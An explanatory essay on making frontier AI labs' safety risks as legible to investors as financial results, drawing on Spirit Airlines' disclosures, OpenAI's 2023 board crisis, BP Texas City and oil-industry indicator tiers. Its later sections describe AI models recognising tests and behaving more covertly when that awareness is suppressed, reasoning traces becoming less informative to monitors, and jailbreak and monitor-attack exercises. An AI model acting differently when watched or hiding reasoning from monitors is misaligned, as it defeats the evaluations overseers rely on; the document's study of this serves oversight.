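# Making AI safety concerns as clear to investors and partners as financial results

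## Why financial trouble is easier to see than safety trouble

Disclosure is a company's release of information about itself that outsiders could not easily get otherwise. Investors use it to judge what a company is worth, lenders to judge whether it will repay, and customers to judge whether it will stay in business. In the United States, the modern rules for financial disclosure go back to the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, and lawmakers and accountants have added to them ever since. The rules are now detailed enough that an outsider can tell fairly quickly from a company's accounts whether it is short of money.

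Frontier AI developers, or labs, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and they can get into safety trouble as well as financial trouble. A model may be able to help someone break into computer networks, the safeguards against such misuse may fail, or a lab may release a model before its own reviewers have finished with it. Any of these could hurt the public and the people who put money into the lab or built a business on its products. That second group is growing. In *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, were all moving toward selling shares to the public for the first time. Labs do publish material on safety, including safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what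 it will do if it finds them. But nothing in that material is like a cash balance, which an outsider can read without trusting anyone's opinion.

### How outsiders learn that a company is short of cash

Spirit Airlines, an American low-cost carrier, came out of bankruptcy in March 2025. On August 11, it filed its second-quarter accounts. Spirit Aviation Holdings' *Form 10-Q* (2025) reported $408 million in cash, down from $902 million at the end of December, and a quarterly loss of $246 million on revenue of about $1.02 billion. In a passage of the filing quoted by Fortune (2025), management said it was unsure that Spirit could comply with its "minimum liquidity covenants" and had therefore concluded that there was "substantial doubt" about the company's ability to continue as a going concern over the next 12 months.

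Companies normally prepare their accounts on the assumption that they are going concerns, meaning that they will stay in business long enough to use their assets and pay their debts as they fall due. A going-concern warning means that this assumption is in doubt. A covenant is a term in a financing contract that gives the lender rights if a stated measure crosses a limit. Under a minimum liquidity covenant, the borrower promises to keep at least a certain amount of cash on hand, and the lender can typically demand early repayment if the borrower falls below that minimum. The danger at Spirit was that losses would push its cash below the minimum, the lender would demand early repayment, and the airline would be unable to pay.

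Other people acted on this at once. The company that processed Spirit's card payments had already asked for more collateral (AirlineGeeks, *Spirit Warns of ‘Substantial Doubt’ Over Continued Operations*, 2025). The shares fell 39% that Tuesday (CBS News, *Spirit shares plunge after airline sounds alarm*), and Spirit filed for bankruptcy again before the end of the month (Value the Markets, *Spirit Airlines files for bankruptcy protection again*). Five features of the financial system allowed these people to act without knowing anything about running an airline.

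One reason financial trouble is easier to see is that financial terms have common definitions. American accounting standards define "cash and cash equivalents" as money in hand plus investments so safe and short-term that they are nearly money, so the term means the same thing at Spirit as at a cable company. Slightly longer-term investments go on a separate line, where Spirit had $118 million in December and nothing in June.

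Spirit also had to report its results by a set deadline, which for an airline of its size was 40 days after the end of the quarter. The fortieth day was a Saturday, and Spirit filed on the Monday. A company that misses the deadline must promptly file a notice explaining why, so even a missing report is visible.

An audit is an independent check of a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. Auditors examine a listed company's annual accounts in full and give the quarterly ones a lighter review, so Spirit's June figures were unaudited. Even so, chief executive Dave Davis said the auditors had required the going-concern language, according to Particle.news' *Spirit Airlines Flags 'Going Concern' Risk After $245.8 Million Q2 Loss*. If that is right, an outside party made Spirit include a statement that management might have preferred to leave out.

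The fourth feature is liability for misstatement. The chief executive and finance chief of a listed American company personally certify each quarterly and annual report, and investors who lose money because of a false or misleading statement can sue. The statement must be material, which under the US Supreme Court's test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) depends on whether a reasonable investor would consider the fact important to a decision. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts assess events that may never happen by weighing how likely they are against how large their effect would be. This matters for AI because an improbable disaster can be material if it is big enough.

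Finally, finance has thresholds, agreed in advance, that trigger consequences when a company crosses them. In 2026, the British chip designer Imagination Technologies warned of "material uncertainty", the British counterpart of "substantial doubt", over its future. It lacked the cash to meet the liquidity terms of its loan after its 2025 revenue fell to $65.1 million, even though it also described trading as stronger (Ingham, 2026, *Imagination Technologies warns of 'material uncertainty' over future*). A month later, the American internet and cable provider Optimum Communications gave the same kind of warning because it had too little cash and committed financing (Larkin, 2026, *Optimum*). A lender can read the warnings from the airline, the chip designer and the cable company in the same way, even though the businesses have little in common.

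Financial figures can mislead even when nobody manipulates them. Spirit's own filing shows a net profit of $72 million for January 1 to March 12, 2025, when the airline was still in bankruptcy. Spirit lost $287 million on its operations in those ten weeks, but a $421 million gain from the reorganization turned the loss into a profit. The bankruptcy also reset the value of the airline's assets, so figures from before and after that date are not comparable, as Spirit Aviation Holdings warned. Forecasts can mislead too. To win approval for its exit from bankruptcy, Spirit told a federal judge to expect a net profit of $252 million in 2025, as Gulf Times reported, but it lost $257 million in the first three and a half months after leaving. The August warning was not a precise prediction either. Spirit kept flying until May 2, 2026, and blamed high oil prices when it stopped, according to This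 Was News' *News on May 02, 2026* (2026).

The five features let people catch such errors. A reader can subtract the one-off gain or compare the forecast with the result, because these figures are reported in agreed terms.

### A safety worry put to the same test

OpenAI has an internal panel, the Deployment Safety Board, that reviews models before release. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing OpenAI for more advanced AI until 2024, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the panel had evaluated it. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) outlines her testimony. In this field, an evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An outsider in 2023 had almost no information to judge whether the skipped review was a serious breach or a lapse in paperwork.

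Safety trouble was harder to see partly because safety had no agreed definition. Helen Toner, a director of OpenAI at the time, said in her deposition that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry". Lopatto (2026), covering the trial, interpreted this to mean that there is no clear-cut way to test for safety. Toner said the panel's own methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Two labs could each announce that a model had passed its safety review and mean different things.

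OpenAI had no deadline for reporting on such reviews either. As late as July 2024, a group of US senators wrote to Sam Altman, the chief executive, to ask how the company was evaluating progress on its own safety commitments (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). A listed airline has to publish its cash balance, so nobody needs to write and ask for it. No outside auditor was checking on the public's behalf that the panel's reviews took place.

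Fraud law covers what a company tells its investors about safety as well as sales, and it applies to private companies too. But a plaintiff must point to a statement definite enough to be false. American courts tend to dismiss general assurances, such as a promise to take safety seriously, as puffery that no reasonable investor would rely on.

The biggest difference between financial and safety trouble was in the thresholds that trigger consequences. When a model was released before its review, no lender gained a right and no contract changed. The incident did affect the board, but slowly. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, it was one of the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman. They had no smaller, automatic penalty available.

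### The removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which governed the whole organization, announced that Altman was leaving. OpenAI (2023) explained in one sentence that, after a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job. The announcement included no examples or documents and did not indicate what he had not been candid about. When the Associated Press (2023) asked, a spokesperson did not immediately respond.

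Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI. It at first responded calmly in public, saying that it remained committed to Mira Murati, the technology chief whom the board had made interim chief executive, and to her team (O'Brien, 2023). It was less calm in private. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in 2026 that he had no notice of Altman's firing and could not get clear answers from directors about their reasons. He guessed that there might have been "jealousies". He reassured customers that their service would continue, and he tried to hire both Altman and Greg Brockman, the co-founder who left with him. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* gives the fullest account.

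Most of OpenAI's workforce backed Altman's return, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. Emmett Shear, the board's second choice of interim chief, in effect backed it too. He replaced Murati on November 19 and threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On November 21 the board agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

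The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what had happened. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the review itself (Fortune, 2024). According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the cause was a loss of trust between Altman and the directors, not a concern about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

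More came out in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business went to trial. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist and a director who had voted to remove Altman, testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying". His document for the board was 52 pages long (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Murati's testimony was the most relevant to safety. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety panel, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO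 Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, 2026). Altman rejected the claim that he was dishonest. The jury found against Musk (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but his claims concerned a breach of charitable trust, and the verdict did not settle whether the directors had been right about Altman.

One reading is that the board had a real concern that outsiders had no way to assess. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that Toner told the court there was "no one single cause", only a pattern. A pattern of private messages and small evasions does not cross any threshold an investor would recognize. WilmerHale concluded that the public statement of November 17 accurately recounted the board's decision and its reasons, yet the statement gave Microsoft, the staff and the customers nothing they could act on.

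The other reading is that the directors had a weak case, explained it badly, or both. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. When lawyers questioned him before the trial, Sutskever said that most or perhaps all of the screenshots in his document had come from Murati, and that he had not spoken to several of the people it named. One passage in the document appears to cover the same safety-panel episode that Murati later described. Asked whether the model had eventually gone through the panel, Sutskever said he did not know.

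The harsher reading better explains the events of that week. The directors had 52 pages, and Nadella still could not get a clear answer out of them. They could have briefed him and Shear in confidence, and nothing about the science of AI safety prevented it. Yet even a better-prepared board would have lacked the established procedure that auditors have for reporting their doubts. Auditors sometimes conclude, as OpenAI's directors did, that they can no longer rely on what management tells them. If an auditor resigns for that reason, a listed American company has four business days to report the departure. It must disclose the auditor's warning and ask the auditor for a public letter stating whether the company's account is correct. Investors know how to interpret such a letter. OpenAI's directors had the same sort of doubt but no such procedure, so they had to improvise one on a Friday afternoon.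 In a podcast played at the trial and quoted by California Insider, Altman said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work". He called that a governance failure.

WilmerHale ruled out product safety as the motive, so this is only indirectly a safety case. The directors doubted what management was telling them, including whether models had been through review. That is more like doubting the bookkeeper than finding money missing from the accounts.

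### What silence should tell an outsider

In economic theory, the lack of rules should matter less than it seems, because outsiders can draw conclusions from what a company does not disclose. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), developed this argument for sellers who know the quality of their goods and buyers who do not.

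Suppose three labs have safety scores of 90, 60 and 30. Outsiders know the three scores but not which lab has which. Each lab wants outsiders to rate it as highly as possible and can either publish proof of its score or keep quiet.

If all three labs stay silent, outsiders can only rate each at the average, which is 60. The best lab scores 90 and would gain 30 points by publishing, so it publishes. The average of the two silent labs is then (60 + 30) / 2 = 45. The middle lab had nothing to gain by publishing when it was rated 60, but now it would gain 15 points, so it publishes too. Outsiders then know that the last lab's score is 30, even if it publishes nothing.

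The same reasoning works for any number of labs with different scores. The best lab still silent always scores above the silent group's average, so it gains by disclosing. Economists call this unraveling. If it worked in practice, no regulator would have to force labs to disclose, and outsiders could treat every gap in a safety report as bad news.

It depends on three conditions, though, and labs often fail to meet them.

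All but the worst lab will disclose only if disclosure does them little harm. Suppose publishing sets a lab back the equivalent of 20 points. The best lab still publishes, since 90 − 20 = 70 beats 60. The middle lab stays quiet, because publishing would leave it with 40 and silence gives it 45. Outsiders can no longer tell the middle lab from the bad one. If publishing set a lab back 35 points, the best lab would end up with 55, less than the 60 it gets while everyone is silent, so the unraveling would never start. Labs do face such harms, since a detailed account of what a model can do may help attackers and competitors, and any admission may help a plaintiff.

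Outsiders also have to know that the lab holds evidence. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) shows how a bad result can stay hidden when they don't. Suppose there are six labs, two each at scores of 90, 60 and 30. In each pair, one lab has tested its models, and the other has nothing to publish because it has not. Outsiders cannot tell which is which. The tested labs at 90 and 60 publish their results. Four labs remain silent: the three untested ones, at 90, 60 and 30, and the tested 30, which is hiding its result. Outsiders rate each silent lab at the group's average, (90 + 60 + 30 + 30) / 4 = 52.5. The lab hiding its result is therefore rated 52.5 instead of the 30 it deserves, because outsiders cannot distinguish it from a lab that has not tested its models.

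The claims also have to be checkable. If any lab can announce a 90 and nobody can disprove it, all three will. Outsiders will then ignore the announcements and go back to treating every lab as a 60, which hurts the good lab most. Toner's remark about alchemy is a warning that a fair part of AI safety still rests on claims nobody can check.

In November 2023 many people around OpenAI seem to have reasoned much as Grossman and Milgrom would predict. They assumed that a board with strong evidence would show it, and because this board showed none, they concluded that it probably had none. They were wrong, since Sutskever's 52-page document existed, although they may have been right that it would not have persuaded them. Disclosure was risky for the people who held the evidence. Sutskever had sent the document in a form that would disappear because he was worried about leaks.

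Financial rules deal with all three conditions. A listed company has to publish its figures even when doing so hurts it, everyone knows that it has a cash balance, and auditors and courts make the figure credible. For AI labs, the second condition looks the easiest to meet, because a lab can list the tests it has run without revealing anything that an attacker could use. In the example with six labs, such a list would bring outsiders' rating of the lab that hid its score of 30 back down to 30. But outsiders would still rate an untested lab at the average of 60, so a lab that feared a bad result would do better not to test at all. The list therefore only works alongside a set of tests that outsiders expect every lab to run.

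## Choosing safety measures that outsiders can interpret

Outsiders can't expect the same safety figures from every lab until the labs and the people who rely on the figures agree on what to count. But agreement alone doesn't make a figure useful. In the early 2000s, American oil refineries all calculated one safety figure the same way, and BP's executives trusted it in the years before one of their refineries exploded.

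### The parts of an indicator

A safety indicator is a number that a company calculates the same way every time, so that readers can compare one quarter, site or company with another. The refineries' figure was the recordable injury rate, which is the number of injuries and illnesses that federal rules require an employer to record, multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the hours that everyone at the site worked. Since 100 employees work about 200,000 hours in a year, a rate of 1 means roughly one recorded injury or illness a year for every 100 workers at a plant of any size.

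A lab designing its own safety metric might start with AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. If the lab wants to count how many times an agent oversteps its permissions, it first has to define the event precisely enough that two engineers reading the same log would agree on whether it happened. "The agent misbehaved" is too vague, but "the agent changed, copied or deleted data on a system that its user had not given it access to" comes much closer.

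The measure then needs severity levels, because otherwise ten trivial slips look worse than one disaster. The lowest level might cover damage that the lab can undo on its own machines, the middle one anything that reaches a customer's systems, and the highest anything that does lasting harm to outsiders. The measure also needs to be a rate, such as incidents per million hours of agent use, so that growth in the business does not look like a decline in safety. The reporting period has to be long enough to contain some incidents and short enough for people to still act on them. A quarterly period would match the financial accounts.

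A named person should be accountable for the figure, much as a finance chief certifies the accounts. The lab should also decide in advance at what value it will act and what it will do. For example, it might suspend a type of task after two middle-level events in a quarter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a paper on how to judge labs' safety policies, distinguishes key risk indicators, which are proxies for the level of danger, from key control indicators, which are proxies for the strength of the safeguards. It recommends setting thresholds with a safety margin, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. If five events would mean serious trouble, the lab should therefore act at two or three.

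### A good injury rate at a dangerous refinery

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a processing unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. At 1:04 p.m., the control system showed the operators 7.9 feet of liquid in the tower when the real level was 158 feet. Emergency valves then opened and sent the liquid into a disposal drum, which overflowed through a stack open to the air. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured more than 170.

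BP's executives had a similar problem with the refinery as a whole. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB)'s *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) traces what they knew. In July 2004, the refinery's managers told BP's head of refining and marketing that their injury rate was the "best ever". A month later, the refinery's process safety manager told colleagues that Texas City accounted for more than 90% of the BP group's refining losses from process accidents so far that year. Staff completed 95% of the process safety tasks on the company's list in 2002 but only 79% in 2004, after BP dropped the completion rate from its bonus formula.

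Both views of the refinery persisted into the last days before the explosion. The site's business plan, dated March 15, 2005, warned that someone would probably die at the refinery within 12 to 18 months. On March 17, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". A BP vice president later said that executives had considered stepping in at Texas City but had not, because injury rates had improved.

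At the CSB's urging, BP set up an outside inquiry into all five of its US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker, explained how the injury rate had misled people. The rate mostly measures personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time. Explosions are so rare that they hardly affect it, so it is a poor measure of process safety, which concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and other failures that can blow up a plant. BP had become good at preventing personal accidents, and the panel found that the improving rate, combined with a poor understanding of process safety, had given the company a "false sense of confidence". The panel did not think BP was unusual, since federal rules required companies to track only injuries.

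BP also had better figures. Texas City recorded 399 unplanned escapes of material in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. The increase is more likely to have been real than a result of better reporting, because the accident losses, the unfinished safety tasks and the condition of the equipment were also signs of poor safety. But better reporting was a plausible explanation at the time, because reports of near misses at the refinery rose even faster, from 701 to 1,801 over the same period.

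Injuries and leaks are lagging indicators, which measure harm or failures that have already happened. Overdue inspections are a leading indicator, which measures conditions that tend to come before harm. The Baker panel wanted BP to use both kinds, reasoning that major accidents are too rare, and their causes too varied, for past accidents to predict the next one. It also warned that leading indicators are imperfect, because a pipe can fail the day after an inspection.

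A leading indicator also doesn't work without a common definition. BP's Toledo refinery counted each point where inspectors measure a pipe's thickness and reported 1,803 overdue at the end of 2005. The Carson refinery counted whole piping systems, each with many such points, and reported about 360. A reader would have thought Toledo was five times worse. The Whiting refinery counted both ways and had 250 overdue piping systems and 51,870 overdue points.

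Counts of near misses were even harder to interpret. Cherry Point reported an average of 295 a year and Carson 36. The panel did not believe this gap reflected a real difference in safety, and concluded that some refineries were failing to notice or report near misses. At three of the five refineries, more than half of the maintenance technicians who answered its survey thought that their colleagues did not bother to report minor incidents. A low count can therefore result from underreporting as well as from safe operation.

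### The oil industry's four tiers

The CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to develop better indicators. API published the result in April 2010 as *Recommended Practice 754*. The current edition (2021) sorts events into four tiers, which a lab could adapt roughly as follows.

| Tier | What an oil company counts | A possible equivalent at a lab |
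|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escapes of material with serious consequences | An agent damages an outside company's systems |
| 2 | Escapes with lesser consequences | An agent enters an outside system but does no lasting damage |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as running equipment beyond its safe limits | A safeguard stops an agent from entering an outside system |
| 4 | How well staff carry out safety work, such as repairs, inspections and training | Overdue fixes, or the share of AI use that the lab monitors |

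In *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion*, Keim (2012) explained why the definitions are strict in some tiers and loose in others. Companies publish Tier 1 and Tier 2 events every year, so they all have to count them the same way. The event rate is per 200,000 hours worked, like the injury rate, so a refinery with four events in 4 million hours has a rate of 4 × 200,000 / 4,000,000 = 0.2. For Tiers 3 and 4, each site chooses indicators that suit its own equipment and shares the results with its employees, but does not have to make them public.

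The tiers form a pyramid, with many small failures at the bottom and a few disasters at the top. *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, explains that minor events tend to come before major ones, so a rise in minor events may be a warning. This works only if both have the same causes. Small leaks can come from the same corroded pipes as large ones, but twisted ankles do not lead to explosions. The same condition applies when an AI lab chooses its bottom tier. A chatbot's rude replies are easy to count, but the count is probably a poor predictor of whether an agent will break into a network.

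Companies adopted the standard quickly. Keim reported that 21 of them, with 91% of US refining capacity, had sent API their figures for 2011. Publication was slower. API planned to release industry totals for 2012, anonymous company results for 2013 and named results for 2014, nine years after the explosion. Companies needed time to set up their reporting systems and settle borderline cases, and API had to post at least 25 clarifications of what belonged in the top two tiers. The CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* describes how the standard's third edition also made companies weight events by severity. Keim's evidence that the standard was useful consisted largely of webinar attendance and conference talks, which show that companies were using it but not that it prevented explosions.

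### What a lab could measure

Serious incidents per million hours of agent use would be the closest match to the oil industry's published rate. It shows whether agents are getting safer for a given amount of use, but it can fall while the total number of incidents grows. If a lab has four incidents in 20 million hours one quarter and six in 60 million the next, the rate halves from 0.2 to 0.1 even though there is more harm. An insurer paying the claims would care about the total. The rate also depends on how fast the model works. If a new model does the same work in half the time and causes the same number of incidents, its rate doubles. Publishing the raw count and a rate per million tasks alongside the hourly rate would deal with both problems.

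Time to detection, the delay between the start of an incident and the lab noticing it, shows how long a fault can run unchecked. It leaves out incidents the lab never notices, and better monitoring can make it worse. If a lab detects three incidents after one, two and three hours, its average is two hours. If a better monitor then uncovers two old incidents that began 60 and 90 days earlier, the average jumps to about 721 hours. Labs should therefore report newly found old incidents separately, and readers should not penalize them for finding these incidents.

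Overdue fixes are a good leading indicator because they are known weaknesses that a company has not dealt with. An overall completion rate doesn't show which fixes are late. Texas City's rate for 2004 was 79%, which was below its 90% target but not obviously alarming, while the rate for tasks that came out of accident investigations was 33%. A lab should report the age and severity of its overdue fixes. Readers should also remember that a lab that never looks for weaknesses will have no overdue fixes.

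Labs' safety frameworks set capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards, such as the ability to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. The distance between a model's test results and such a threshold is one of the few forward-looking measures. But the next model may cover that distance in one step, so a score of 60 against a threshold of 80 does not mean the lab has much time left. The score also reflects only what the testers got the model to do, and a more skilled user may get it to do more.

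Much of the risk may arise inside the lab, where staff use powerful models to write code and do research, sometimes before the public has access to them. The share of this internal use that the lab monitors shows how much could go wrong unseen. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests reporting several other figures alongside it, including how long models work without human steering and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Even if a lab monitors 98% of internal use, the other 2% may include the most sensitive work. Coverage also doesn't measure how well the monitoring works. David Rein of METR, an organization that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, according to Charnock and colleagues, found several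 new vulnerabilities.

Attacks on safeguards give a more direct measure of quality. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, timed how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, or about 40-fold, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). But every system the institute tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass, so a critic could cite that result as truthfully as a lab could advertise the longer times. The time also depends on the attackers' skill and tools, and if somebody publishes a working jailbreak, the next person may need only minutes.

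Safety staff and computing budget are easy to audit, and a sudden cut should worry investors. But they measure effort, which can rise because things are going badly. Maintenance spending at BP's Texas City refinery rose by 33% in 2003 and 2004, but the US Chemical Safety Board found that much of the increase went to breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. A lab can also inflate its safety headcount by relabeling people's work. The budget is most informative alongside results, such as the number of overdue fixes.

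Finally, a lab could count the exceptions it grants to its own safety framework, such as a release that goes ahead before its safety review is finished. Investors in OpenAI had no way of seeing this kind of event in 2023. A rising count suggests that commercial pressure is overriding the framework. A count of zero may mean that the lab follows its rules, that it has rewritten them so that nothing counts as an exception, or that managers approve exceptions verbally without recording them. Outsiders can learn little from the count unless the lab also publishes every change to the rules.

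### How much zero incidents can prove

Zero failures is the most attractive safety result a lab could publish, but its strength as evidence depends on how many chances there were for something to go wrong.

Suppose an agent performs n tasks, each with the same probability p of causing a serious incident, and the tasks are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of no incident in a single task is 1 − p, so the chance of none in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5%:

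(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean record would be below 5%.

After 1,000 clean tasks, the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. After 1,000,000, it is 3/1,000,000, or 0.0003%. Even at the lower rate, a lab whose agents perform 100 million tasks a year could have up to 300 serious incidents a year, compared with up to 300,000 at the higher rate.

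The bound also assumes that the lab notices every incident. If its monitors catch only a fraction d of incidents, the bound becomes 3/(n × d), so monitors that catch half would double it to 6/n. The bound can't be calculated without knowing d.

A lab can't realistically run enough tasks to show that its agents' risk of causing a catastrophe is acceptably low. Suppose society will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that the agents cause one. At 100 million tasks a year, that allows at most one catastrophe per trillion tasks. Demonstrating a rate that low would take about 3 trillion tasks without a catastrophe, or 30,000 years of operation.

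Even 3 trillion tasks would not be enough if the future differs from the past, and an unprecedented catastrophe is likely to come from something absent from the record, such as a more capable model, a new kind of access or an attacker with a new method. The tasks are also not independent. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so if a rare instruction makes one copy dangerous, it makes all of them dangerous. A million tasks without that instruction provide almost no information about how the model will respond to it. The Texas City refinery had also run for a great many hours without a major explosion before its disaster. The Baker panel warned that time without an accident can make people complacent, as they forget why the safeguards are there.

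A clean record is still useful for common, moderate harms, where the sample is large and conditions change slowly. For catastrophes, outsiders have to rely on leading indicators and on tests that deliberately create dangerous conditions.

### Why AI measurements can decay

Unlike a pressure gauge, an AI model may be able to detect that it is being tested, so its behavior in the test could be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere.

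*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) separates three questions about an AI test: whether it measures the intended property, whether its conditions resemble real use, and what conclusions the result can support. BP's injury rate did not measure the intended property. The second question is a particular concern for AI models because they can detect differences between a test and real use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models notice that they are being tested. They collected 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Each model's score was the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model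 from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The results of an unchanged safety test can therefore become less meaningful with each new model.

Recognizing a test does not necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research by Sheshadri and colleagues that measured 25 models' compliance when they believed they were being observed and when they did not. The gap exceeded one percentage point in only five models. The paper also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models that mentioned being in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. *The Evaluation Differential*, however, describes experiments in which OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research directly altered a model's reasoning. Suppressing thoughts about being tested increased covert behavior, and adding such thoughts reduced it.

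These results are compatible if the effect is small in most models and large in a few. That would not reassure an investor who depends on one lab's model, since it could be one of the few. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 models with publicly available weights, argues that safety claims based on tests can mislead unless they specify which aspect of test awareness was measured. A lab could at least publish its model's recognition score beside its test results. A 1% rate of harmful behavior in tests is more reassuring if the model cannot tell the tests from real work.

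Many models write out steps of reasoning before they answer or act, and labs read this text, often with the help of another model, to catch bad intentions early. This presents a related problem, because the text may leave things out. Li and colleagues note that a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions gives only a minimum for how often this happens. If a lab reports that signs of deception in its models' reasoning fell by half over a year, the models may have become more honest, or their reasoning may have become less informative, and the count alone does not show which.

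The second possibility has become more pressing. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of advanced models. It found that many of the properties that allow people to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic has told prospective investors that its ability to measure its models' alignment, meaning how well their behavior matches what their developers intend, "may decline".

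Every AI safety indicator needs a second figure showing how well the measurement works. For monitoring, a lab can plant violations and publish the share its monitors catch. This is imperfect, because a model may recognize a planted case or behave differently in a real one. But if the catch rate drops, readers know not to treat a fall in reported incidents as an improvement.

### Whether to publish the numbers at all

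Some people who want more outside scrutiny of labs doubt that publishing safety figures will provide it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that many safety details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They also note that an assessment can become misleading within days or weeks because labs keep changing their models and the software around them. Charnock and colleagues add that figures on internal AI use could help attackers and competitors, and could push those competitors to speed up their own research. Once a figure matters to investors, a company may also be tempted to improve the number without reducing the danger. Texas City seems to support the skeptics, since BP's executives might have looked harder at the refinery if they had never seen its injury rate.

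The objection about secrecy is a good reason to withhold details, such as how a monitor works or which attack defeated it, but a weaker reason to withhold the number of overdue fixes. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries, delaying sensitive items and giving the rest privately to regulators or trusted outside reviewers. Oil companies already do much the same, publishing the top two tiers of their information and keeping the lower two mainly for each site's own use. Because figures go stale, a lab could mark each one with a date and model version to show what it covers, and update it after a major release.

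Uncertain figures are still worth publishing if the lab states the uncertainty. Suppose a lab detects 12 serious incidents in a quarter, and in drills its monitors catch between 50% and 90% of planted violations. The true number is then probably between 12/0.9 and 12/0.5, or about 13 to 24. If the lab detects 30 the next quarter, with the same catch rate and a similar amount of use, the range is about 33 to 60. Because the ranges do not overlap, an insurer has good grounds to think that incidents have increased and to ask why, even without knowing the true figures. If the lab had published only the counts of 12 and 30, a skeptic could have attributed the whole increase to better detection.

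BP knew that its Texas City refinery had recorded 607 leaks in the year before the explosion, but keeping such figures inside the company did not protect the people there. All 15 who died were in or around contractors' trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the unit that exploded. A contractor that knew about the leaks could have asked BP to put its trailers somewhere else.

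## Turning a lab's safety framework into regular reports

Labs don't yet publish safety figures as regularly as listed companies publish their accounts. Their closest equivalent is the reports they issue under their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve of the twenty companies that had promised a framework, at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul or later, had published one by December 2025.

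### From a threshold to a published decision

OpenAI's treatment of hacking shows the steps. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves an account of how a model could lead to severe harm, and OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it could open a new route with no real precedent.

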